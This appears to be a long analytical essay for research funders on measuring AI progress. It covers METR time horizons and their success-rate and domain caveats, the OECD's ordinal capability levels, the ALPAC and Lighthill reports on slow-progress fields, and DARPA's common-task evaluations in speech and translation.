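Most headline figures use the 50% horizon, partly because it is the easiest to estimate. Using a different success rate can change which model ranks first. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's results for the leading models of the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Among the earlier models, Grok 4 led at 50% with 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3's 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 led with 20 minutes each.

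The same can happen with domains if success falls more steeply in one than in the other as tasks get longer. Suppose AI has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in law and 40 minutes in accounting, but *β* is 0.6 in law and 1.2 in accounting. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by (ln 4)/*β* doublings. That is 2.3 doublings in law, which gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and 1.15 doublings in accounting, which gives 18 minutes. Law is therefore ahead for someone who can check the work and throw away half of it, but accounting is ahead for someone who needs the work to be right four times in five.

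Neither success rate suits every purpose. A hospital would want far more than 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An attacker who can retry freely might be content with 10%. But retrying helps less than you would expect from the curve, since agents fail every time on many tasks near their horizon.

The scale also matters because doubling times count every tenfold increase in horizon as equal, whether from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A small improvement in a model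 can therefore make its horizon appear to jump across that range.

Fithian's data come from software tasks, and nobody knows whether other domains have a flat stretch in the same place. If computer use does, it was about to enter that stretch in 2025, when its time horizon was a few minutes, and some of its later growth in minutes would have required little improvement in ability. Comparing doubling times between a domain at 5 minutes and another at 5 hours could then be quite misleading, even with perfect data on both.

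### The work that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks cover a small and unrepresentative part of paid work. In 2025 METR observed that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks in its comparison mostly left out the key skills of both. The comparison has no trend line for nursing, so a funder can't tell from it whether AI is advancing slowly or quickly there.

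There is some reason to expect slower progress in the missing domains. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can easily check the answer, as it can with code or a mathematics problem. Easy checking also makes a task suitable for a benchmark. The domains that are easiest to measure are therefore likely to be the easiest to improve, so an average over existing benchmarks will tend to overstate progress in work as a whole.

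METR's November 2026 update included a few tasks chosen to need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Faisal adds, though, that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The tasks are too few and the ratings too coarse to calculate a doubling time for judgement. But they do suggest that the important boundary may lie within domains rather than between them, since a single research project can include code that a computer can check and a choice of question that it can't.

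AI companies have begun to publish data on their own staff's work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on tasks its employees had assigned than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026) tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated that horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

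Part of this gap may come from Naam's method. He estimated horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's combined capabilities index, which gives each model one number for overall ability, instead of comparing METR's measurements directly with the companies' data. This conversion gives a model the same horizon for repairing software as for planning an experiment, so it can't account for differences between kinds of work. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, no system could reach an 80% success rate at any length.

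The change over time is harder to explain away. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. In 2025 METR had said it did not know whether performance on real work lagged benchmarks by a constant factor or was improving at a different rate. A constant factor would be fairly harmless, because funders could still compare growth rates. If Naam is right, performance on real work is improving more slowly than on benchmarks, at least in these two companies, and forecasts based on benchmark doubling times will give dates that are too early. The data cover only four months at one company, but they concern AI research, where one would expect benchmarks to match the work unusually well.

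### The OECD's levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are five-level scales based on human abilities, including several that have few good benchmarks. In the first ratings, AI was at level 3 for language and level 2 for manipulation, the handling of objects. These scales are probably more useful than a time horizon for software to a ministry that wants to know what AI still can't do across a whole hospital.

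The OECD's levels are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distance between levels. The step from level 2 to level 3 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4, and level 3 on one scale is not equivalent to level 3 on another. Growth rates calculated from the levels therefore depend on how the levels are numbered, and are not a reliable measure of AI progress. Suppose that over the next two years AI climbs from 3 to 4 in language and from 2 to 3 in manipulation. Both would appear to advance at half a level a year. If the OECD had instead numbered its levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, keeping the same order and descriptions, language would appear to advance seven times as fast as manipulation.

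Levels this broad also hide progress between them. A robot might become far more dexterous without meeting the description of the next level, then reach it after one small improvement. A council that looked only at the ratings would see several years of stagnation followed by a sudden advance.

The OECD can still say when AI reaches a particular level. If level 4 on some scale described the ability to work safely among strangers, a government might reasonably prepare for that level however far it is from level 3. Repeated ratings would show how long AI took to reach each level, which the first set alone can't.

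### The fastest domain may not be the most urgent

Suppose that a funder had perfect time horizons for every domain. Ranking them by doubling time would still be a mistake if the purpose was to prepare for what AI will be able to do, because the date when a domain starts to matter also depends on where AI is now and how far it has to go. If the horizon is *h*, the horizon that matters is *H*, and the doubling time is *D*, the time remaining is

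*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

In domain A, AI has a horizon of 1 hour, which doubles every 4 months. AI starts to matter there at 16 hours, which takes four doublings, or 16 months. In domain B, the horizon is 2 hours and doubles every 8 months, but AI starts to matter at 4 hours, which takes one doubling, or 8 months.

| Months from now | Horizon in A | Horizon in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
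| 8 | 4 hours | 4 hours, the level that matters |
| 16 | 16 hours, the level that matters | 8 hours |

After eight months the two domains have the same horizon, but A's is growing twice as fast. B has already reached its threshold, while A is still two doublings short. A funder who ranked the domains by speed would put A first and get to B too late.

The date is also less certain for B, the slower domain. ErnestScribbler's possible error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon is about 1.2 doublings. For A, that is nearly 5 months in either direction, so AI could reach the threshold anywhere from 11 to 21 months from now. For B, it is nearly 10 months, so AI could reach the threshold as late as about 18 months from now or could have passed it already. If the errors went in opposite directions, AI might reach the threshold in A first. Better human timings would therefore be more useful in B than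 in A, even though less seems to be happening in B.

To get a date from the UK AI Security Institute's doubling times for cyber tasks, a minister also needs a threshold, which is the length of task that would let an attacker do serious damage to a hospital or a power company. People who defend such networks can judge that better than people who test AI. The threshold may be short for a hospital with old, unpatched software and much longer for a bank, in which case the two have different deadlines on the same curve.

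## The ALPAC and Lighthill reports on slow progress

Funders also have to decide what to do when AI is improving slowly in a domain. The United States faced this decision over machine translation in the 1960s, and Britain faced it over much of AI research in the 1970s. In each country, a public body asked for an assessment, the findings were discouraging, and researchers lost funding. Such an assessment can be accurate but still a poor basis for a forecast, and even a good forecast of slow progress may not justify ending funding.

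### How ALPAC tested machine translation

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported research on machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins's history of the committee, *ALPAC* (1996), estimates that American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million. The larger figure included computer equipment, work abroad, and $59,000 for the committee itself.

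The committee thought such research could deserve support either because it was intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or because it clearly promised early savings or a better service. The agencies had funded it mostly for the second reason, so the committee judged it as a practical service.

It also set a demanding standard by requiring a computer to produce useful English without human editing. Nobody had achieved that for general scientific text. The US Air Force's translation service processed about 100,000 Russian words a day, but people corrected the output. A 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research compared how well readers coped with the Air Force's translations, both edited and unedited, and with ordinary human translations.

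| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The machine service was not fast or cheap either. Its main competitor was the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent texts to thousands of part-time translators.

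| Service | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation, edited | $36 per 1,000 Russian words | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
| Air Force's outside contractors | $33 per 1,000 Russian words | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 per 1,000 English words | 15 days for 50 pages |

The costs are not perfectly comparable. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, which makes the last price look a little too low. But the machine's price also looks too low, because it excluded overheads and equipment costs.

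Better software would not have closed the gap, because editing accounted for 31% of the machine service's cost. Even output that needed no editing would have brought the price down only to about $25. The Air Force spent another 40% on recomposing the pages, and much of the delay came from documents queuing between stages. A funder who looked only at the quality of the machine's English would have missed most of what made the service slow and expensive.

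One of the committee's calculations was harsher on machine translation than the reading test justified. Hutchins explains that the committee counted readers' time as a cost and concluded that human translation was cheaper than unedited machine output for any document with more than 20 readers. This assumed, based on the committee's own experiment, that unedited output took twice as long to read. If it took only 21% longer, as in the table, the break-even point would be about 95 readers, although that ignores how much less they would understand.

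ALPAC's evidence was weakest on change over time. ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. The tasks were too different for this to show that machine translation had got worse. The 1954 program handled only a small set of chosen sentences, such as one about the price of crude oil, while the later systems had to translate an article on space biology without having its vocabulary added to their dictionaries first. Hutchins thinks the comparison was perhaps a major flaw, and notes that two of the four systems were still prototypes. ALPAC was making the fair point that the 1954 results had raised false hopes. But it had no measurements of the same task in different years, so although it knew fairly well how good machine translation was, it had little idea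 how fast it was improving.

### What ALPAC recommended and what followed

ALPAC still recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without judging it by its practical use in translation. It also wanted work on better tests of translation quality, faster ways to produce translations, and aids for human translators. An experiment at a West German military translation agency, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text, impressed the committee. Translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

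The academy's reviewers worried that officials would read the report as a reason to end support for computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore wrote a statement proposing $2.5–3 million a year for the field, enough for four or five centres. By ALPAC's count, the government had been spending an average of $2 million a year on machine translation and related work, so Pierce was proposing to move the money to a different kind of research rather than save it.

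There was a good argument for doing so. Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written that the field had hit a "semantic barrier", because a computer could not translate well until it understood the text in some sense. Under Whittlestone and Clark's rule for heavily studied but slow fields, money would likewise have gone to research on the obstacle.

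Hutchins writes that the report nevertheless ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and that interest in the subject became almost shameful. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions with projects still going and observed that "the bloom is now off the rose". But the report can't have caused all of the decline. Hutchins lists projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan that had ended in 1962 and one at Harvard that ended in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Some projects also continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

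Hutchins mainly criticises ALPAC for considering only what US government agencies needed, which was mostly to read Russian. Those agencies had little use for a translating machine. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The government spent only about $13 million a year on all translation, so even a free and perfect machine could not have saved it more than that. The European Coal and Steel Community, which worked in four official languages, had a greater need, as did companies that sold goods abroad. In terms of the marginal-value formula, ALPAC estimated the importance of machine translation from a single customer. Its advice was reasonable for that customer, which was paying for the research and wanted to know what it would get. Many people also took the advice as a judgement on whether anyone should fund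 the field, but it was much weaker for that purpose.

### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to reconstruct how he carried out the survey. Lighthill worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40. He finished it in 1972, and the council published it with four replies the following year in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

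Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose.

| Category | Kind of work | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | Machines that replace people in particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or analysing chemicals | Some respectable results, but far below expectations |
| B, building robots | Machines that imitate human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or playing chess, without doing a useful job | Very disappointing, with no good case for treating AI as one field |
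| C, computer-based study of the nervous system | Computer models of the brain and of human psychology | Some respectable results, mainly for psychology |

He also called B the "bridge" category because its supporters said it connected the other two, but he thought it was failing. He expected that over the next 25 years A would merge into engineering and C into psychology and biology, while B would lose its prestige and then its funding.

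Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program solves a problem by trying sequences of steps, with 10 choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Faster machines therefore do little for a program that searches blindly, and the problem gets worse as the program has more facts to combine.

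Programmers avoided this with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing what a program tries first. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but noted that people had to supply them separately for each kind of problem. After 25 years of research, the best chess programs played like a good amateur at an English county club, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had supplied the rules for recognizing a strong position. He was encouraged by programs for narrow, well-understood problems, but found the evidence on general-purpose programs "wholly discouraging".

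### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, thought the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research. Its purpose was to find general principles of intelligent behaviour, which engineers developing products and biologists studying brains had little reason to look for. He considered the combinatorial explosion the only serious argument against category B, and said that AI researchers had known about it for years and that nobody could yet tell how far better heuristics would overcome it. The explosion is a decisive objection to blind search, but it doesn't show how good heuristics will become. The arithmetic supports him, since a heuristic that cuts the choices at each step from 10 to 2 reduces a ten-step problem from 10 billion sequences to 1,024.

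Sutherland also disputed which category deserved credit for the successes. Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, had written a program that followed English instructions about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it, but thought its main contribution was to the psychology of language, in category C. Sutherland answered that it depended on ten years of work in category B. Donald Michie, who led one of the Edinburgh groups, noticed that Lighthill had put computer chess in B but robots that pack parcels in A. These choices matter because a category defined by its lack of applications will tend to look unproductive, since its ideas are credited to other categories once they prove useful.

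Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He argued that many of the programming ideas claimed for AI had come from elsewhere, and that "artificial intelligence" was too vague a label to have a funding policy about. He thought it would be equally disastrous to declare the whole field good or bad. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh shared Lighthill's doubts about the technology but thought AI had great scientific value, because researchers who write a theory of the mind as a program can see its faults as soon as they run it.

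Michie criticized how Lighthill conducted his survey. Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers but had not asked for their views, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He also had not asked to see the experimental robots when he visited Edinburgh. Michie compared such robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight, not to carry passengers.

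In June 1973 Lighthill debated his findings on BBC television with Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, a leading American AI researcher. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. He also rejected Lighthill's categories. In a passage that Agar quotes, he wrote that anyone who took them seriously would find that most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

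ALPAC's conclusions were easier to check than Lighthill's. A critic could repeat the reading test or add up the costs again, as Hutchins did with the $20 million. Critics had no such way to test whether category B was "disappointing", because that depended on what Lighthill had expected and which projects he put in it. He measured the field partly against its own wild predictions, and Sutherland rightly objected that a foolish forecast is no measure of the value of what researchers achieved. Lighthill also used ALPAC's finding about the needs of US agencies as evidence about AI in general, calling machine translation the most notorious disappointment in category A and citing the American report as proof.

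### Whether Lighthill caused the cuts

Many accounts treat Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the slump in AI research that people later called an "AI winter". An overview published with an online copy of the report by Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the research council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but on a smaller scale than its supporters wanted.

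Agar's archival work makes the report look less like an independent cause of the funding cuts. He found that the council had steered Lighthill towards certain conclusions before he began. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on Agar, calls this "quite a strong steer" and adds that the council was worried about costs. Lighthill may have needed little persuading, since Agar shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. If the council already had doubts, it might have cut the money without his report, though perhaps more slowly and with less damage to the field's reputation.

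Some of what happened after 1973 was also the result of a local quarrel at Edinburgh, not a judgement about the speed of progress. Agar cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that other departments resented the AI researchers for their publicity and light teaching duties. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

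The report contained no costed recommendations, and the published version left out Lighthill's comments on particular British projects. As a result, outsiders could not check whether his general argument applied to the groups that stood to lose funding.

### From slow progress to a forecast

ALPAC had good evidence for a pessimistic forecast for the next few years. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors. J.C.R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of the Bunker-Ramo Corporation told the committee that they would not advise their companies to start a machine translation service. Garvin was working on machine translation himself, so his reluctance is better evidence than an outsider's would have been.

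The evidence was a much weaker guide to the next twenty years. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but thought it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would learn what they needed to know. ALPAC acknowledged that a sudden advance was possible but very unlikely. It had no repeated measurements, so it had no trend to extrapolate.

Lighthill looked much further ahead on weaker evidence, and was right about a good deal. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect the 20th century to produce general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and none had appeared by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 25 years after he wrote, but it used very fast search and a method of judging positions that people had largely designed, much like the programs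 he had described. He was too pessimistic about some narrow tasks. He thought computer recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques.

Lighthill's success means that critics can't dismiss his report just because general-purpose AI arrived later. It doesn't show that his method was reliable, because the combinatorial explosion couldn't establish whether or when heuristics would improve, and nobody could have proved him right in 1972. A harder question is whether Britain should have reduced its research even if it had known that general AI was decades away.

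### The cost of leaving a slow field

Machine translation eventually became good enough for ordinary people to use every day, mainly through systems that learn from huge collections of translated text and run on computers far more powerful than any available in 1966. More money for the Air Force's system would probably not have brought this about much sooner. The grammatical research ALPAC favoured may not have either, although Pierce was right that small experiments had been deceptive and that researchers needed large bodies of text.

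By withdrawing, the US government gave up much of its influence over this work and left others to decide what happened to the remaining expertise. Hutchins records that the Texas project started again in 1978 with money from Siemens, a German company. One of the four systems whose output ALPAC printed was probably a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which became a well-known commercial translation system. The US defence research agency, DARPA, later had to build up language research again.

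Sutherland had warned of a similar loss in Britain. He expected that without basic AI research there would soon be too few trained people for the practical and biological work that Lighthill wanted to keep. But he thought much of the British field was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that Britain had so few first-class researchers that it would be unwise to spend, say, £1 million on them at once.

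Britain renewed its support for AI research in the 1980s. A meeting in September 1982 reviewed research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that apply stored expert knowledge to particular problems. The research council accepted its findings, which became part of the Alvey programme, a national effort in computing research. In October 1982, Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years earlier, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a report on British AI that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

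Both sides could draw support from this. Knowledge-based systems were close to the work Lighthill had praised in category A, especially a program that used detailed expert knowledge to work out chemical structures. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". But as Sutherland had said, the programming languages and trained people that such work required came at least partly from basic research. The need to rebuild suggests that Britain had lost most of a decade in which it could have trained more people. It doesn't prove that the cuts caused the field's weakness, since Sutherland had found the field weak before they happened.

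A funder can estimate whether a loss like this is worth preventing. Suppose the research council with £50 million thinks that household robotics is going nowhere, but could keep one good group together for £1 million a year. Each year there is a 5% chance that the field takes off. If it does, a country with a trained group gains an advantage worth *D* over one that has to start from nothing. Leaving aside whatever the group discovers in the meantime, it is worth keeping if

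5% × *D* > £1 million,

which means that *D* must be more than £20 million. If the yearly chance is only 1%, *D* must be more than £100 million. A forecast of slow progress lowers the chance and so weakens the case for the group, but it settles the matter only when combined with an estimate of *D*. Neither ALPAC nor Lighthill made one.

The same calculation makes a much weaker case for a large programme. At £10 million a year and a 5% chance, *D* would have to exceed £200 million, and a group ten times the size is unlikely to give a country ten times the head start. This favours keeping a small number of good people in a slow field, which is roughly what Sutherland proposed in 1972. He wanted the council to send young researchers to the best American laboratories, buy a PDP-10 so they could continue their work at home, and give five to seven years of support to each of the few people in Britain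 who showed real promise.

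## DARPA's speech and translation programmes with measured targets

From the mid-1980s the defence agency DARPA built its speech and translation programmes around the repeated tests that ALPAC had lacked, and the standards body NIST often ran them. By 2005 DARPA was using the scores to decide which research teams to keep. The scores were useful for comparing teams on a task DARPA had already chosen, but they are a much weaker guide to which task a funder should choose, partly because they reflect the funder's past spending.

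### Why DARPA turned to testing

ALPAC had left sponsors wary of language research, and its chairman, John Pierce, later criticised speech recognition too. In the late 1960s a typical system could recognise about ten words from one speaker, with about 85% accuracy. *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006) quotes Pierce's advice from 1969 that researchers should ask themselves "why they are working in the field".

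The computational linguist Kenneth Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends* that Pierce's attacks on "glamour and deceit" caused a funding winter in speech and language. He credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with ending it in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, add that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Church took part in the revival, so the account relies partly on his own memory, but the reasoning is plausible because a sponsor who fears being fooled by a demonstration has more reason to trust a test that the researchers didn't write.

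### How a common test works

The method, often called common-task evaluation, has five steps:

1. The sponsor chooses a task, such as transcribing news broadcasts, and fixes the scoring rule.
2. All the teams receive a shared body of training data, for example recordings with correct transcripts.
3. An examiner prepares a test set and keeps it hidden until the test date.
4. Each team runs its system on the test, and a computer program scores the results.
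5. The sponsor compares the teams, and repeats the exercise on a schedule, often yearly.

The hidden test matters because a team can easily overrate its own system. Roukos (2006), in *Rosetta*, reports that IBM's system got 13.7% of words wrong on the Arabic news broadcasts that the team used during development, but 24.4% on the hidden test. One cause was a Lebanese broadcaster that barely appeared in the training data. For Mandarin, the gap was only half a percentage point.

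The usual score for speech is the word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the speaker actually said. Suppose someone says "the ship will reach port on Friday" and the system writes "the ships will reach the port Friday". It has replaced "ship", added "the" and left out "on", which makes three errors in seven words, or 43%. The rate is not simply the share of words missed. In a teaching example from ISIP, a speech research group, a system gets one of four words right but still has an error rate of 100%, because it also adds a word. For Mandarin, researchers usually count characters, since written Chinese has no spaces between words.

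Results from IBM and BBN Technologies show how quickly these rates could fall for broadcast speech. IBM used a 2004 test set, and BBN used recordings set aside for development in 2008.

| Task | Team | Earlier error rate | Later error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, 2004 recordings | IBM | 23.2% in December 2005 | 13.5% in June 2006 |
| Mandarin, 2004 recordings | IBM | 21.7% in December 2005 | 12.6% in June 2006 |
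| Arabic, 2008 recordings | BBN | 13.0% with its second-phase system | 10.8% with its third-phase system |
| Mandarin, 2008 recordings | BBN | 8.8% with its second-phase system | 8.3% with its third-phase system |

The BBN figures come from *AGILE*, the team's report to DARPA (Makhoul 2010). Each row compares two systems on the same recordings, so the fall within each row is real. But the rows can't be joined into one trend. IBM's 13.5% and BBN's 13.0% don't show that Arabic recognition stood still for a year or two, because both the recordings and the team had changed.

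DARPA also replaced tasks when they became too easy or too narrow. For about five years its speech researchers worked on Resource Management, in which people read out queries about naval ships using a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The successor task, described in Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development*, added unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. NIST followed the same policy in its tests of searching recorded speech, and its *SDR Evaluation Approach* lists increasing the realism and difficulty each year as part of the design.

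If a system has a 5% error rate on the old task and 20% on the new one, a chart of speech recognition errors will jump when the task changes, even if the technology improved that year. To avoid this, an examiner has to run the same systems on both tasks for at least one round. The field is still replacing its tests. According to Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*, error rates on a standard set of clean read speech are now only 1.5–2%, and researchers have moved to meetings, accents and noisy recordings.

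### GALE's pass marks

In 2005 DARPA launched Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), a five-year programme to turn Arabic and Chinese broadcasts and text into English that military analysts could use. DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, BBN and the research institute SRI International. NIST ran the yearly translation tests.

| | Accuracy on text | Accuracy on speech |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's estimate before GALE | 55% | 35% |
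| Target for year 1 | 75% | 65% |
| BBN's team in year 1, Arabic | 75.3% | 69.4% |
| BBN's team in year 1, Chinese | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| Target for year 5 | 95% | 95% |

Olive, who managed GALE, thought that BLEU, the standard automatic score for translation, was a great research tool but was not sensitive to whether a translation was accurate or comprehensible. So for GALE's pass marks, people edited each machine translation until it had the same meaning as a human one, and the examiners divided the number of edits by the number of words to get an error rate. In Olive's worked example, a sentence about an assassination in the Iraqi city of Baquba needed 11 edits in 33 words, which is 67% accuracy. The machine had placed the killing in "the city of penalty". Correcting that counted as one edit, the same as changing "the brothers" to "your brothers", although an intelligence analyst would care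 far more about the city.

The score also depended on who did the editing. Roukos compared two groups of editors on the same 18 Arabic documents. The official editors found error rates of 19–21% for the three teams, while IBM's editors found 33–34%. Both groups ranked the teams in the same order, but with a pass mark of 75% accuracy, all three would have passed with the official editors and failed with IBM's. This is good reason to trust the ranking more than the error rates themselves, and to be careful with the apparent 20-point jump in GALE's first year, because its starting point was an estimate.

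Continued funding depended on the targets. DARPA's contract with SRI, signed in November 2005, covered one year for $13.9 million and included four twelve-month options to extend the work, worth about $59 million in total (DARPA, 2005). *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* (Bergstein, 2006) reported that DARPA could drop the worst team each year or close the whole programme. John Makhoul, who led BBN's team, called being dropped "unthinkable" in The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*.

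DARPA dropped no teams in the first year. The teams had largely met the targets, and DARPA's managers judged that each had made enough progress to continue. They then made the rule stricter by requiring high accuracy on most documents instead of on average. Suppose a system translates seven documents at 90% accuracy and three at 40%. Its average is 75%, which would have met the first year's target for text, but it would fail a rule requiring 75% accuracy on at least 80% of the documents. The stricter rule is closer to what an analyst needs, because an analyst who can't read Arabic can't tell which three translations are bad.

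By GALE's third year, the speech targets were 85% accuracy on 85% of the Arabic and 80% accuracy on 80% of the Mandarin, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*. BBN's team passed all four of its Arabic translation targets, which covered news and informal material in both text and speech. In Chinese, it passed only the web text target and narrowly missed the other three, though it had the best results of any team.

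BBN, the leading team, kept its funding after missing those targets. The team analysed the documents that had failed, listed the most common causes of error and planned special work on Chinese for the next phase. It found that human translators were also less accurate in Chinese than in Arabic, so part of the gap probably came from the language rather than the research. UPI (2009) reported in July 2009 that BBN had received a further $14 million for its work on Arabic, and Defense Industrial Base (2010) described an award for the final year that covered both languages.

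Accounts of the final result are favourable but imprecise. Boland's *Fighting Words* reports, from an interview with the later DARPA manager Bonnie Dorr, that translation errors for unstructured Arabic audio fell from 35% to 10%, with similar figures for Chinese. A 10% error rate would miss Olive's target of 95% accuracy but meet the 90% target given in later press reports. The starting point is also uncertain, because Olive had given 35% as the accuracy on speech before the programme, not the error rate.

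The system was useful well before it reached any of these levels. According to Olive, by May 2005 US Central Command was receiving 5,000 Arabic documents a week and using software he rated at about 55% accuracy on text to select only 300 for human translators. This selection requires much less accuracy than replacing a human translation, the demanding use that ALPAC had considered. A funder who knew only the accuracy score would have missed most of the system's value at 55%, and could easily have overestimated how much another ten points would help with selection.

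### Small gains and similar methods

Church later worried that the testing movement had gone too far. Few papers in his field included an evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. He and others had wanted to make room for a different kind of work, but in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) complained that this left little room for anything else. He and Hestness described the literature as turning into "a giant leaderboard", where publication depends on numbers and hardly at all on insight. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole field, since researchers can raise the score without learning much about language.

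GALE offers some support for the complaint. Bergstein found that the teams had few secrets and that everyone was repeatedly adjusting algorithms. Many of the improvements in Makhoul's report are tiny. A new way of grouping Chinese words cut errors by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and better Arabic language models cut them by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Yearly contracts probably made this worse, because a team that might be dropped next autumn has little reason to try a method that will do worse for three years before it does better.

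But small gains added up to most of the drop in BBN's Arabic error rate, which fell by about a sixth on the 2008 recordings. Without a common test, researchers could not have known which changes helped. Church and Hestness still prefer evaluation to what came before, which they describe as debates dominated by the opinion of the highest-paid person. Researchers also followed each other without leaderboards. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) traces several swings of fashion since the first digital computers, from information theory to formal logic and back to statistics.

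Two of BBN's partners, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, added neural-network components to their speech systems for GALE, and LIMSI found that they reduced errors by about 5%. The tests showed that a minority method could help, but the groups added it to their existing systems because that was the easiest way to improve the next year's score. Neural networks later replaced most of those systems. A funder who wants that kind of change probably has to set aside some money that doesn't depend on the yearly test.

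### Did testing speed up progress?

Reasonable evidence suggests the tests made people work harder and helped them find their mistakes. Before the first GALE evaluation, a BBN scientist said colleagues were answering email at three in the morning. IBM cut its speech recognition errors by 42% in about six months, and its hidden-test results showed which broadcasters it had neglected.

It is much harder to show that the testing, rather than the money, caused this progress. GALE brought large contracts, new data and deadlines together, and DARPA had no similar programme with the same budget but no tests. In IBM's own breakdown of its gains of seven percentage points in Arabic, about two and a half points came from more training data, some of it supplied through GALE, and the rest came from changes in method. If Church is right that only a programme built on testing could win funding, then testing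 did speed up progress, but partly by persuading sponsors to pay for research.

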